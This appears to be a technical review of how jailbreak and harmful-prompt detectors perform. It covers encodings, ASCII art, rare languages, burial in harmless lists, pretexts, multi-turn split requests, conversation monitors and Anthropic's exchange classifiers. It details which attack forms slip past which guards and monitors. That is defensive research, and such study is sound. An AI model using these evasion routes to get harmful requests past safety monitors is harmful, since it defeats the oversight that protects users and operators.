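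On the in-house set, however, that arrangement could detect at most 53.5% of the harmful prompts, because GPT-5.2 would never receive the ones PIGuard passed. Blocking a prompt when either detector flags it would avoid this limit, but would also block at least 52.3% of the benign prompts. Adding a form detector makes more sense for injections, where it catches attacks that a harm question misses.

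### Telling a generalist what to look for

A generalist could instead be told what to look for. Waibl and colleagues tested this only on plain requests, and they described categories of harm rather than forms of attack. Adding a list of the benchmark's eleven harm categories to the longer, policy-style instruction raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 86.1% to 89.8%, still below the 93.9% it reached with the one-line instruction.

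Almost all the errors were missed harmful requests. GPT-5.2 detected about 92% of harmful requests with the short instruction, 82% with the long one and 87% with the list. The list had no consistent effect on the other three models. Compared with the long instruction alone, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 1.8 points, made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered the accuracy of Mistral Large 3 by 2.8 points. Waibl and colleagues suggest that a longer instruction may lead some models to infer exceptions and classify less explicit requests as harmless, but they did not test this.

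These results give little indication of what would happen if the instruction described role-plays, false authority and encodings. Such a description might help a generalist look past a pretext to the request inside. It might equally teach the generalist to flag the pretext, which would raise the detection rate on jailbreaks but make a detector that judged harm well respond to form instead, as some other detectors do. An experiment would need to include benign requests in the same wrappers to distinguish these effects.

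## Harmful meaning as a signal

Content guards and generalist models are meant to judge the request itself, whatever form the attack takes. The better detectors of both kinds flag about nine in ten plainly worded harmful requests. A detector that catches a plain request can still miss the wrapped version for three reasons:

- Undecoded text: the detector fails to recover the request from a code, a drawing or a language it handles badly.
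- Dilution: the request is in plain words, but the harmless text around it outweighs it in the verdict.
- Reinterpretation: the detector recovers the request but accepts the pretext and treats the purpose as legitimate.

A detector might fail to decode the tablecloth question when it is written in ROT13, miss it when it comes fifth in a list of eight, or classify it as harmless because a museum conservator would have a good reason to ask it.

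These causes should affect the results differently. Yin and colleagues' defence reduces a prompt to an outline and rebuilds it. They argue that if two different prompts produce the same outline, nothing rebuilt from the outline alone can reliably preserve the difference. The same reasoning applies to undecoded text. If a detector can't distinguish an encoded harmful message from an encoded harmless one, it must flag both at the same rate, whether that rate is high or low.

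Dilution should depend on how much harmless text surrounds the request and where the request appears in it. If harmless padding has little effect on a detector's detection rate but a pretext lowers it, the most likely cause is reinterpretation.

### The same requests in nine forms

The in-house jailbreak set of Waibl and colleagues allows a close comparison because every technique starts from the same 620 harmful and 100 benign requests. (For rare languages, failed translations reduced these to 547 and 99.) The table gives medians for the 14 generalists and the five dedicated attack detectors.

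| Median share flagged | Generalists, harmful | Generalists, benign | Dedicated, harmful | Dedicated, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix | 90.8% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Stray characters in sensitive words | 91.0% | 0.5% | 38.4% | 51.0% |
| Encoding | 91.4% | 2.1% | 54.7% | 43.0% |
| Rare language | 80.2% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| ASCII art | 10.1% | 0.5% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| Structured markup | 96.2% | 43.5% | 89.4% | 82.0% |
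| Psychological framing | 85.9% | 16.8% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Request last in a harmless list | 91.7% | 0.5% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Request elsewhere in a harmless list | 89.4% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |

Each median is calculated separately, so a row doesn't describe any single detector. For one detector and one technique, the detection rate is uncertain by up to four points either way and the false-positive rate by up to ten.

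The nonsense suffix is the technique in this set closest to a plain request, since it only adds a few meaningless words to the original wording. Compared with its detection rate on the suffix, the typical generalist's rate is slightly lower on most techniques, about 11 points lower on rare languages, and nearly zero on ASCII art.

GPT-5.2's results are even more stable. Its detection rates average 92.0% on plain requests in the ten harm categories that the jailbreak set also uses, and range from 88.8% to 96.5% with eight of the nine techniques. The comparison isn't exact because the plain set contains some requests that the jailbreak set omits, but those eight techniques seem to have barely lowered GPT-5.2's detection rate.

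ASCII art accounts for about 548 of GPT-5.2's 859 misses on the in-house set. Excluding ASCII art would raise the model's detection rate from 84.4% to 93.6%.

Detectors miss some harmful requests even without a wrapper. GPT-5.2 detected 99.8% of plain requests about cyberattacks but only 66.6% of those about self-harm. These requests used no encoding or pretext, so the model probably applied a different standard of harm from the benchmark's. The three causes can explain only the additional misses that a wrapper produces.

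The generalists' median detection rate of 96.2% on structured markup overstates how well they recognize harmful requests, because they also flagged a median of 43.5% of the harmless requests in the same format. This markup can contain explicit commands to ignore safety training. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, flagged 92.9% of the harmful requests in markup and 1.0% of the harmless ones. A detector can therefore judge a request separately from the commands around it, although many don't.

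### Codes, drawings and rare languages

The results for encoding show why a detection rate needs a matching false-positive rate.

| Encoded requests flagged | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 30.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.0% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.2 must have decoded most of the requests, because it could not have separated harmful from benign ones so well otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected more of the harmful requests but also flagged most of the harmless ones, so much of its detection rate is a response to the encoding itself. Anthropic's separate safety classifiers may be responsible, as they were for most of the model's false alarms overall. PIGuard flagged harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate, as expected of a detector that can't decode the text and treats codes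 as suspicious. Ministral 14B's two rates were also close, but it let most encoded text through.

GPT-5-mini seems to decode some encodings but not others. The encoding category includes letter substitution, which leaves words fairly legible, and Base64, ROT13, Morse code and Braille. If each makes up an equal share of the category, a detector that caught nearly all the letter substitutions and a few of the rest would score roughly the same 29% as GPT-5-mini.

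GPT-5-nano is even smaller, yet it flagged 93.6% of the harmful messages and 2.3% of the benign ones, so model size doesn't explain this weakness. GPT-5-nano took 1.81 seconds per prompt and GPT-5-mini took 0.95, so GPT-5-nano may have done more intermediate work before answering. Waibl and colleagues set reasoning to the minimum that each generalist allowed and limited each reply to a few tokens, which left little room to decode a message step by step.

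Of the 19 detectors tested on ASCII art, 17 flagged fewer than half of the harmful drawings. PIGuard flagged 90.0% of them but also 88% of the benign drawings, and LLM Guard flagged every drawing, harmful or benign.

Lakera Guard flagged 43.1% of the harmful ASCII art drawings and 44.0% of the benign ones, so its verdict provided no information about harm. GPT-5.4 was slightly better at telling the two apart, flagging 21.3% of harmful drawings and 1.0% of benign ones. Because Lakera Guard's 43.1% is also the dedicated detectors' median, the generalists' lower median of 10.1% does not show that they cope worse with ASCII art.

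How much these misses matter depends on whether the target model can interpret the drawings, which Waibl and colleagues did not test. They drew the entire request in ASCII art, whereas a published version of the attack draws only the sensitive words. If the target model is no better at interpreting the drawings than the detectors were, most of these prompts would fail anyway. But a target model with time to reason might interpret drawings that a detector answering immediately did not.

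The generalists differ more on rare languages. GPT-5.2 flagged 88.8% of the harmful translations, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, flagged 41.1% and Ministral 14B flagged 39.1%. None of the three flagged more than 1% of the benign translations. Haiku detected 76.6% of the same requests with a nonsense suffix, so its detection rate was about half as high for the translations. Translation errors may have caused some of these misses, but GPT-5.2's result shows that most of the harmful meaning survived.

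Lakera Guard flagged 83.2% of the harmful translations and 20.2% of the benign ones, close to its rates on plain requests. It apparently responds to harm in languages that the other dedicated detectors mostly fail to interpret.

### What decoding restores

Yang and colleagues compare a content guard's detection of plain and transformed prompts, which BELLS-O does not do. They ran the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on the same 1,879 harmful requests they gave their perplexity filter, in plain form and after each of the ten transformations. Five transformations were jailbreak templates, two hid the request in programming tasks, and the other three were Base64 encoding, a Caesar cipher and translation into Zulu. The guard's detection rate fell from 81.64% on the plain prompts to 57.48% on the transformed ones.

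The paper reports separate rates in the text for Base64, the Caesar cipher and Zulu. The average for the other seven follows from the overall rate. The last column shows results with a decoding step and extra training, the two parts of the paper's proposed detector, DecipherGuard.

| Harmful prompts flagged | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
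| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| Other seven (average, calculated) | 76.4% | 97.2% |
| All ten | 57.48% | 94.05% |

The three transformations that hide the words account for about 20.5 points of the 24-point fall. The other seven lowered detection by only about five points on average, though the effect could vary widely among them. Llama Guard 3's extra misses therefore come mainly from text it didn't decode.

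OpenAI's moderation service, which Yang and colleagues also tested, has a different weakness. Its detection rate fell from 76.64% on plain prompts to an average of 39.19% across ten attacks. The gains they report over it imply that it caught almost none of the Base64 or Zulu prompts and at most about 11% of the Caesar ones. Its average on the other seven attacks must then have been about 55%, which is still more than 20 points below its rate on plain prompts. A decoder would not help with most of those misses, because the templates leave the request in words.

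DecipherGuard first tries to decode the input as Base64. If that fails, it identifies the language and translates Zulu into English. For anything else, it tries each Caesar cipher shift until a language detector recognises English. Llama Guard then classifies the result.

Decoding without the extra training raised the overall detection rate from 57.65% to 76.23%. (The starting figure differs slightly from the earlier one.) If the gain came entirely from the three transformations that decoding can undo, their average detection rate rose from about 13% to about 75%, most of the way back to the rate on plain prompts.

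The extra training had a larger effect, but probably for a different reason. Yang and colleagues trained Llama Guard on 940 jailbreaks of the same ten kinds, all labelled unsafe. The trained guard detected 92.31% of the test jailbreaks without a decoding step. It must have caught at least 74% of those in Base64, the Caesar cipher and Zulu, even if it caught every prompt from the other seven transformations.

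The guard probably learned from the 940 examples that text in forms such as Base64 and Caesar ciphers is always labelled unsafe, which is a response to attack form. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it to decode the text. Harmless requests in the same three forms would have settled the question, but the 2,000 safe prompts were ordinary instructions. A guard that decodes should also handle harmless encoded text better than one that matches form, since it would classify the message by its content.

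The full DecipherGuard detected 98.74% of the Base64 prompts, while the original guard detected 81.64% of the plain ones. Even perfect decoding would only recover the plain prompt, so the extra 17 points must come from the training.

The decoding step added 37.7 milliseconds to a median of 333, or 11%. Nearly all of this came from the Caesar cipher, because the program has to check the language after each shift. The figure for Zulu is only half a millisecond, but that is the median over all prompts, most of which were not in Zulu and needed no translation. A user who writes in Zulu would also have to wait for Google's translation service.

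The calculation also covers only the codes the developer anticipated. Each additional code needs its own decoder and adds another check to ordinary inputs. The calculation excludes requests for an encoded answer, which appear harmless until the model replies.

### Burial in harmless text

Burying a harmful request among innocent questions tests whether harmless text dilutes the signal of harmful meaning, because the request stays in plain words. Waibl and colleagues chose the innocent questions at random or from the harmless category closest to the request. Most generalists did about equally well whether the request came last or earlier, but three did much worse when it came earlier.

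| Harmful requests flagged | Nonsense suffix | Last in list | Elsewhere in list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8% | 92.3% | 76.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 95.3% | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.2% | 88.2% | 32.4% |

Mistral Large 3, a much larger model from the same company as Ministral, missed about two-thirds of the requests in the last column. It caught nearly all of the same requests when they had a nonsense suffix, and it flagged none of the benign lists in either version. The drop in detection can't come from a failure to decode. For the other 11 generalists, moving the request changed the detection rate by no more than about six points.

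The wording of the instruction may explain some of these misses. The model was asked whether a prompt is harmful, so it might classify the whole list as harmless because seven of its eight questions are innocent. An instruction to flag a prompt if any part is harmful might catch some of the missed prompts, but the benchmark did not test this.

An operator could also classify each question separately, which would remove the surrounding text but give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If false positives are independent and occur at rate f per question, the detector flags a harmless list of n questions with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With eight questions, a rate of 0.3% becomes 2.4%, and a rate of 2% becomes 15%. Splitting a role-play in the same way could separate the request from the text that explains it.

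The dedicated detectors' medians on buried requests (5.6% and 6.5%) are probably low because these detectors respond little to harmful meaning in the first place, not because burying the requests diluted it. PIGuard flagged 48.5% of harmful requests with a nonsense suffix and 44.0% of benign ones. LLM Guard caught almost no plain harmful requests in the earlier benchmark.

### Pretexts that change the verdict

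Psychological framing combines role-play, claimed authority, hypothetical scenarios and two related techniques. It keeps the request in fluent language but adds a reason for it. Claude Haiku 4.5's results are the clearest evidence of reinterpretation.

| Harmful requests flagged | Nonsense suffix | Last in list | Elsewhere in list | Psychological framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.6% | 76.8% | 81.0% | 52.5% |
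| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.1% | 84.2% | 83.5% | 72.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.2% | 88.2% | 32.4% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8% | 92.3% | 76.0% | 92.4% |

Haiku handled harmless text around a request well, but its detection rate fell by 24 points when the surrounding text gave the request a purpose. Neither decoding nor dilution explains that pattern well. Mistral Large 3 also did badly on pretexts, but dilution could explain part of its loss. GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern, with no loss on pretexts and a moderate loss when the request was buried, so the two weaknesses can occur separately.

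The pretexts also caused false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 30.4% of benign requests in psychological scenarios, compared with 3.2% of those with a nonsense suffix. The scenarios can contain alarming material of their own, which may explain the false alarms. The same kind of scenario also made the model accept more harmful requests.

A language model wrote each scenario and combined it with the request, so some of the final prompts may ask for something milder than the original request. In those cases, the detector's verdict could be correct even though it differs from the label. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini caught 95.0% and 92.4% of the prompts, so this probably does not explain most of Haiku's misses.

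Yin and colleagues argue that detectors of this kind are fragile because they depend on interpreting the prompt, and the attack tries to influence that interpretation. GPT-5.2's result shows that a detector can resist such influence on this set of prompts. But better comprehension alone wouldn't resolve cases where the pretext would justify the request if it were true. A detector can't check whether the writer works in a museum, and a policy that trusted nobody would also refuse a real museum conservator.

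### The alarming-word explanation

The results on altered text rule out the simplest form of word matching as the explanation for the best generalists' high detection rates, although a detector like the imaginary word matcher described earlier could also achieve high rates on many of these tests. GPT-5.2 detected most harmful requests in both the encoded and translated sets, even though English words don't appear in ROT13 or Zulu. The generalists' median detection rate was 91.0% on a technique that disrupts sensitive words by splitting them or adding stray characters.

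Mistral Large 3's failure on buried requests is also hard to explain by word matching. The request contains the same words wherever it appears in the list, so a word matcher should catch it equally often in every position. Still, a model might recover altered words and then respond to the words rather than their meaning. Only testing on benign prompts that contain such words can rule this out.

XSTest is the usual test set for this. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts written as contrasts. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) used it in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* to test ARBITER, a content guard they trained from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

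They also quote another paper's results for Llama Guard 3 and the newer Llama Guard 4 without false-positive rates, which can be calculated from the detection rate and the share of flags that were correct.

| XSTest prompts flagged | Harmful (of 200) | Benign (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 160 (80.0%) | 8 (3.2%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 155 (77.5%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| ARBITER | 194 (97.0%) | 12 (4.8%) |

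A detector that only matched words would flag similar shares of the harmful and benign prompts. All three guards flagged the harmful prompts more than ten times as often, so they must use something about how the words are combined. Llama Guard 3 therefore responds to meaning when it can recover the text, which makes its near-total failure on Base64 a more informative comparison.

Yin and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of detector, a defence that uses general-purpose models. It flagged 1.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests likely to provoke needless refusals, and 2.2% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. Alarming content therefore did not raise its false-positive rate. However, the defence also checks prompt structure, which may have caused some of the flags on ordinary instructions.

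XSTest has limits as evidence. Its prompts are short and plainly worded, so a guard that handles "kill" correctly there might fail when the word appears in a long role-play. The set has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained on it or on similar examples. Content guards can also still react to individual words in other settings, as they did in tests by Pinneri and Louizos.

A low false alarm rate on XSTest doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. The version of ARBITER in the table flagged 38.45% of the benign prompts in AEGIS2.0, a general safety test set. Another version, trained on AEGIS2.0 data, flagged 13.48%. The two datasets may use different standards of harm, so the false alarms could come from that difference as easily as from word matching.

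ARBITER's results on WildJailbreak provide rare evidence of how a content guard treats harmless requests written in jailbreak style. Islam and colleagues report that it detected 96.15% of the harmful requests and flagged 16 of the 210 benign ones (7.62%). AprielGuard, another guard, had almost the same detection rate but flagged 31% of the benign requests. A content guard can therefore respond to harm inside a jailbreak wrapper without flagging most harmless requests that look similar, but a high detection rate does not show that a guard does this.

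Before giving a verdict, ARBITER generates an argument that the prompt is safe, an argument that it is unsafe, and a short comparison of the two. The evidence is mixed on whether this helps with pretexts and alarming words, though in principle it should, because the guard has to consider both a harmless and a harmful interpretation.

When trained on WildGuardMix, a set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the guard reached an F1 of 88.87% on the matching test set with the two arguments and 89.22% with ordinary reasoning under the same training method. When trained on AEGIS2.0, it did slightly better with the two arguments on all three test sets. Islam and colleagues did not repeat the XSTest comparison without the arguments, so ARBITER's result there may be due more to the rest of its training than to the arguments. Generating the two arguments also made the guard about ten times slower,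 at 0.664 seconds per prompt instead of 0.067.

The written arguments do not reliably show why the guard reached its verdict. Two people checked 200 examples and found that the comparison agreed with the final label in only about 85% of them. ARBITER also lists the phrases on which an "unsafe" verdict is supposedly based. Islam and colleagues deleted these phrases, measured how much the probability of an "unsafe" verdict changed, and concluded that the guard does rely on them.

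That experiment can't show whether a detector responds to harmful meaning or to alarming words, because deleting "steal" from a request also removes much of its harmful meaning. The control described earlier, rewording the request without the alarming word, would remove the word but keep the meaning.

### Larger and newer models

If missed attacks came mainly from poor comprehension, more capable models should miss fewer. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models and found that they differed mainly in false alarms, though the detection rate also fell in three of the pairs. But large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the averages, as the two Ministral models show.

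| In-house requests flagged | 3B, harmful | 3B, benign | 14B, harmful | 14B, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 77.7% | 66.0% | 30.2% | 24.0% |
| Rare language | 73.9% | 20.2% | 39.1% | 0.0% |
| Psychological framing | 92.3% | 82.0% | 69.8% | 21.0% |
| Last in a harmless list | 73.9% | 25.0% | 96.3% | 6.0% |
| Elsewhere in a harmless list | 48.7% | 15.0% | 90.2% | 8.0% |

Across the in-house set, the larger model detected 66.5% of harmful requests and the smaller one 74.8%. On buried requests, however, the larger model's detection rates were 22 and 41 points higher than the smaller model's, and it raised fewer false alarms. It fell furthest behind on encoded requests, where most of the smaller model's apparent success came from flagging encoded text whether or not it was harmful.

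Psychological framing shows the same difference. The smaller model caught more attacks, but it was only ten percentage points more likely to flag a harmful request than a benign one, compared with 49 points for the larger model. Greater capability seems to have made the larger model better at separating harmful from benign requests in these prompts, but less likely to flag the prompts overall. This improvement did not extend to rare languages, where the larger model was worse at separating the two.

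GPT-5.4's average detection rate is lower than GPT-5.2's mostly because of In-the-Wild, where the rate fell by 10.6 points. It fell by between one and three points on each of the other three datasets. Since In-the-Wild may include bare templates, some of GPT-5.4's additional "misses" could be correct judgments about whether a prompt is harmful.

The two gpt-oss models are the exception to the pattern. The 120-billion-parameter version detected 88.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 67.3% for the 20-billion-parameter version, but the larger model also had a higher false-positive rate. The smaller model's figures cover only the prompts on which it gave a usable verdict, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

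Six pairs are too few to establish a rule about capability, particularly since some differ in size and others in release date. All the generalists also ran with minimal reasoning and a one-line instruction, which may have kept stronger models from using abilities that help decode a message or question a pretext. The best models also had little room to improve on most techniques, because they already detected wrapped requests at close to the same rate as plain ones.

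## Intent visible only across a conversation

A guest who has spilled wine could get a chatbot's help with the stain without mentioning it. She could ask which household liquids dissolve plant dyes, then which of those turn white linen yellow, how long a dye takes to set in cloth, and how hot the rinse water can be. Each question is fluent and harmless, and a chemistry student or laundry worker might ask any of them. Her purpose is visible only to someone who reads all four together.

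Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack as one whose parts together achieve a harmful goal that no part achieves alone. In a related attack, the user starts on an innocent topic and moves a little closer to the harmful one with each message. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes how such an attacker uses the model's own earlier replies to steer it. A late message may be only "tell me more about the second one", which can't be understood without the reply before it.

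When an attacker splits a request across several messages, no single message states it in full, whereas a request buried in a list still appears whole on one line. Each message has ordinary perplexity and no recognisable wrapper, and a detector that judges meaning is right to classify it as harmless. A detector that sees one message at a time therefore cannot read the full request, just like a detector that can't decode a cipher. Lowering its threshold would catch more attackers only by also flagging more laundry workers who send similar messages.

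According to *Cognitive Firewall*, human attackers using attacks over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, against defences that kept the success rate of single-turn attacks below 10%. But many of these multi-turn attacks do not split a harmful request across messages. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a collection of 537 human-written attack conversations whose tactics include obfuscation and direct requests, which a single-message detector might catch.

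### What single messages still give away

Pramod and colleagues measured how much the rest of the conversation helps detection. They used 582 harmful goals, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless sequences of tasks. In each conversation, an agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) carries out the requests in a simulated setting. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's messages, simulated the tools and served as the detector in the main test. The detection rates below are for thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

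| What the detector sees and judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message; its action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole conversation; agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Whole conversation; intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |

The top two rows both concern the agent's action, so they give the cleaner comparison. Seeing the earlier messages raised the detection rate by 16 points. Still, 78.4% is high for single messages in attacks whose parts are supposedly innocent. The detector saw the agent's messages rather than the user's, and the agent had the whole conversation to work from. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email long before the final step, so its actions become openly harmful even though the separate requests do not.

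A first flag counts as well timed if it falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that completes the goal. Most badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps. One of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues inspected came before any harmful content appeared. An operator might welcome an early warning, but innocent work can involve the same preparatory steps.

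They also made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most models, detectors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. This suggests the detectors respond to how harmful the conversation sounds as well as to what the agent does.

### A running total of suspicion

In their audit of jailbreak defences, Pratap and colleagues tested a different way to use the history. Their conversation monitor scores each turn and keeps a running total. It converts each score into an increment ℓ, the logarithm of how much more likely that score is in an attack than in a harmless conversation. After turn i, the total is

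Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), with G₀ = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. The total can't fall below zero, so a long harmless opening doesn't build up credit that would hide a later attack. With a threshold of 3, two invented conversations might go like this:

| Turn | Escalating attack: increment | Total | Split request: increment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
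| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.4 (alarm) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No single turn in the escalating attack would trigger an alarm. The last increment, 1.4, means that such a score is about four times as likely in an attack as in a benign conversation, and the total passes the threshold because three mildly suspicious turns come in a row. In the split request, the increments vary around zero, so the total doesn't build up. The rule can add up weak evidence, but a score that is equally likely in both kinds of conversation adds log 1, or zero.

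Pratap and colleagues ran the monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations, 1,000 with each of their six models. The attack succeeded in 2,526 of them (42.10%), about three times the rate for their single-message prompts with no defence. It succeeded in 75.7% of the conversations with DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single-message prompts.

The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks (12.11%) and 523 of the other 3,474 conversations (15.1%). Pratap and colleagues count the 306 as true detections and the 523 as false alarms, and conclude that the monitor does no better than chance.

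The low detection rate is clear enough, but the false alarms may not be false. A "clean" conversation in this count is one without a successful jailbreak, and all 6,000 conversations appear to be attacks. If so, the 523 alarms were correct, because they flagged failed attacks. If an alarm also ended the conversation, as the rule requires, some of the 523 could be attacks that the monitor stopped before they succeeded. The experiment therefore doesn't provide a false-positive rate for harmless conversations.

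Pratap and colleagues also chose the accumulation rule themselves. The published framework they audited evaluates the conversation so far after each turn but doesn't specify how to combine evidence from different turns. They used CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of data. In theory, it has the shortest worst-case detection delay for a given rate of false alarms, as long as the increments average above zero during an attack and below zero otherwise. Requests split across turns can violate that condition.

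The framework's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the individual parts of those attacks were more suspicious, which is plausible given how well single messages did in the test by Pramod and colleagues, who built on the same attacks. But the scoring may also explain much of the gap. A keyword scorer, which is almost useless when no message contains an alarming word, judged half of the 6,000 conversations. Pratap and colleagues do not report the two halves separately. If the keyword scorer caught nothing and the successful jailbreaks were evenly divided between the halves, the language model scorer caught about 24% of those in its half.

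### Judging the question and answer together

Anthropic had a similar problem with the detectors that protect its Claude models from requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past that system.

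Some attacks scattered the pieces of a request through a long, harmless context and had the model put them together. Others made the answer impossible to understand without the question. Suppose the guest tells the chatbot to call wine "the visitor", the tablecloth "the lawn" and salt "snow". The chatbot replies that she should cover the visitor with snow before it sinks into the lawn. A detector that checks only the reply cannot identify it as advice about a wine stain.

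Such disguises can make the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, two attacks of this general kind lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loss varied considerably, so attackers may find versions that reduce accuracy less.

The new design replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the input and then checks the answer together with the input as the model writes it. Because this takes a lot of compute, the final system adds a first screen that uses the protected model's internal activations and needs little compute. The screen passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

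Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to try to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a strategy as a serious jailbreak if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to earlier system | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
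| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system, with activation screen | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Judging the exchange cut the rate of serious jailbreaks per attempt by about half, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, the smaller campaign would still have two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks about a quarter of the time. The three exchange-based systems together give stronger evidence, with eight jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. An advantage this large would appear by chance less than 5% of the time.

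The improvement may have other causes besides the classifier seeing the question. The exchange classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which is larger and more capable than the model used for the earlier output classifier. Later versions used newer models, and the rewards and some of the questions also changed.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. One may still exist. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-classifier sequence either, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

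The false-refusal rate is low. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. But the paper defines the figure as the share of all queries refused, which includes any correct refusals, so mistaken refusals of harmless queries make up at most five in 10,000 queries.

Anthropic describes this refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first published system. That system also increased computation by 23.7%, compared with about 1% now. The drop in refusals is only about a third when measured against the reimplementation in the table, which refused 0.073%. Computation fell by much more in either comparison.

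### An alarm before the harmful answer

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to flag an attack before the model complies. Its detector uses the same running-total rule as the audit, but it computes the scores from the internal activations of the protected model, Qwen2.5-7B, after that model has processed the whole conversation so far. A message that looks innocent alone can therefore score high because of the messages before it.

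If the total is close to the threshold, SafeDream simulates the next three turns several times, using typical attack messages in some runs and typical harmless ones in others. A large gap between the predicted totals triggers an early alarm. Without this step, the detection rate on the main benchmark fell from 88.7% to 75.4%.

The full SafeDream system had a false-positive rate of 7.9% on that benchmark. In the audit, a running total caught 12.11% of successful attacks. The two detection rates are not directly comparable because the conversations and models differ, but adding up scores evidently doesn't prevent good detection. Whether those scores contain any information about earlier turns matters more.

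Yan and colleagues measure how early a detector reacts by its "lead", the number of turns from its first alarm to the first harmful answer. SafeDream's average lead was 1.06 to 1.20 turns on three benchmarks. Five detectors that judged each turn separately had negative leads, from −0.07 to −0.89, so on average they raised the alarm after the harmful answer. For WildGuard, this was partly due to the setup, because they had it label the model's answers and it could hardly react before a harmful one appeared.

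The lead also depends on when an answer counts as harmful. Yan and colleagues counted an answer as harmful when at least two of three classifiers flagged it. If one classifier is enough, SafeDream's lead falls to −1.53 turns, although the other detectors they compared at that setting did even worse. The classifiers assessed each answer without the conversation, so they would miss an answer that is harmful only in context. The benchmarks therefore test attacks that end in an openly harmful answer, and are weaker evidence about requests whose parts and answers all look innocent.

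A long lead is not always desirable. A detector that flagged every conversation at the first turn would have the longest possible lead, but Pramod and colleagues would count nearly all of its flags as badly timed. When Yan and colleagues removed the running total, the lead rose from 1.11 to 1.49 turns, but so did the false-positive rate, from 7.9% to 13.8%.

### A signal between texts

A signal that depends on how texts relate to each other can change even when the texts don't. For example, the instruction to cover the visitor with snow can be about laundry or something else, depending on the question before it. Averaging the scores of separate messages can't capture this difference, because the average is the same however the messages are arranged. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis that found such averaging insufficient by construction.

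Yan and colleagues tested directly whether the order of messages matters by shuffling the turns, without rewording them, in attack conversations and harmless ones on the same topics. The SafeDream detector's AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.633, and a version that processed each turn separately scored 0.517, close to chance. Order clearly mattered, although some of the drop may have occurred because SafeDream was not trained on shuffled conversations.

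The near-chance AUC of 0.517 is harder to interpret because it conflicts with another experiment. Yan and colleagues removed the component that relates turns to one another, and the detector still flagged 83.0% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 9.8%. A detector with an AUC of 0.517 could not achieve those rates, so the two experiments must have used different set-ups. The detector without this component still had activations that depend on earlier text, and these may have supplied much of the information about how turns relate.

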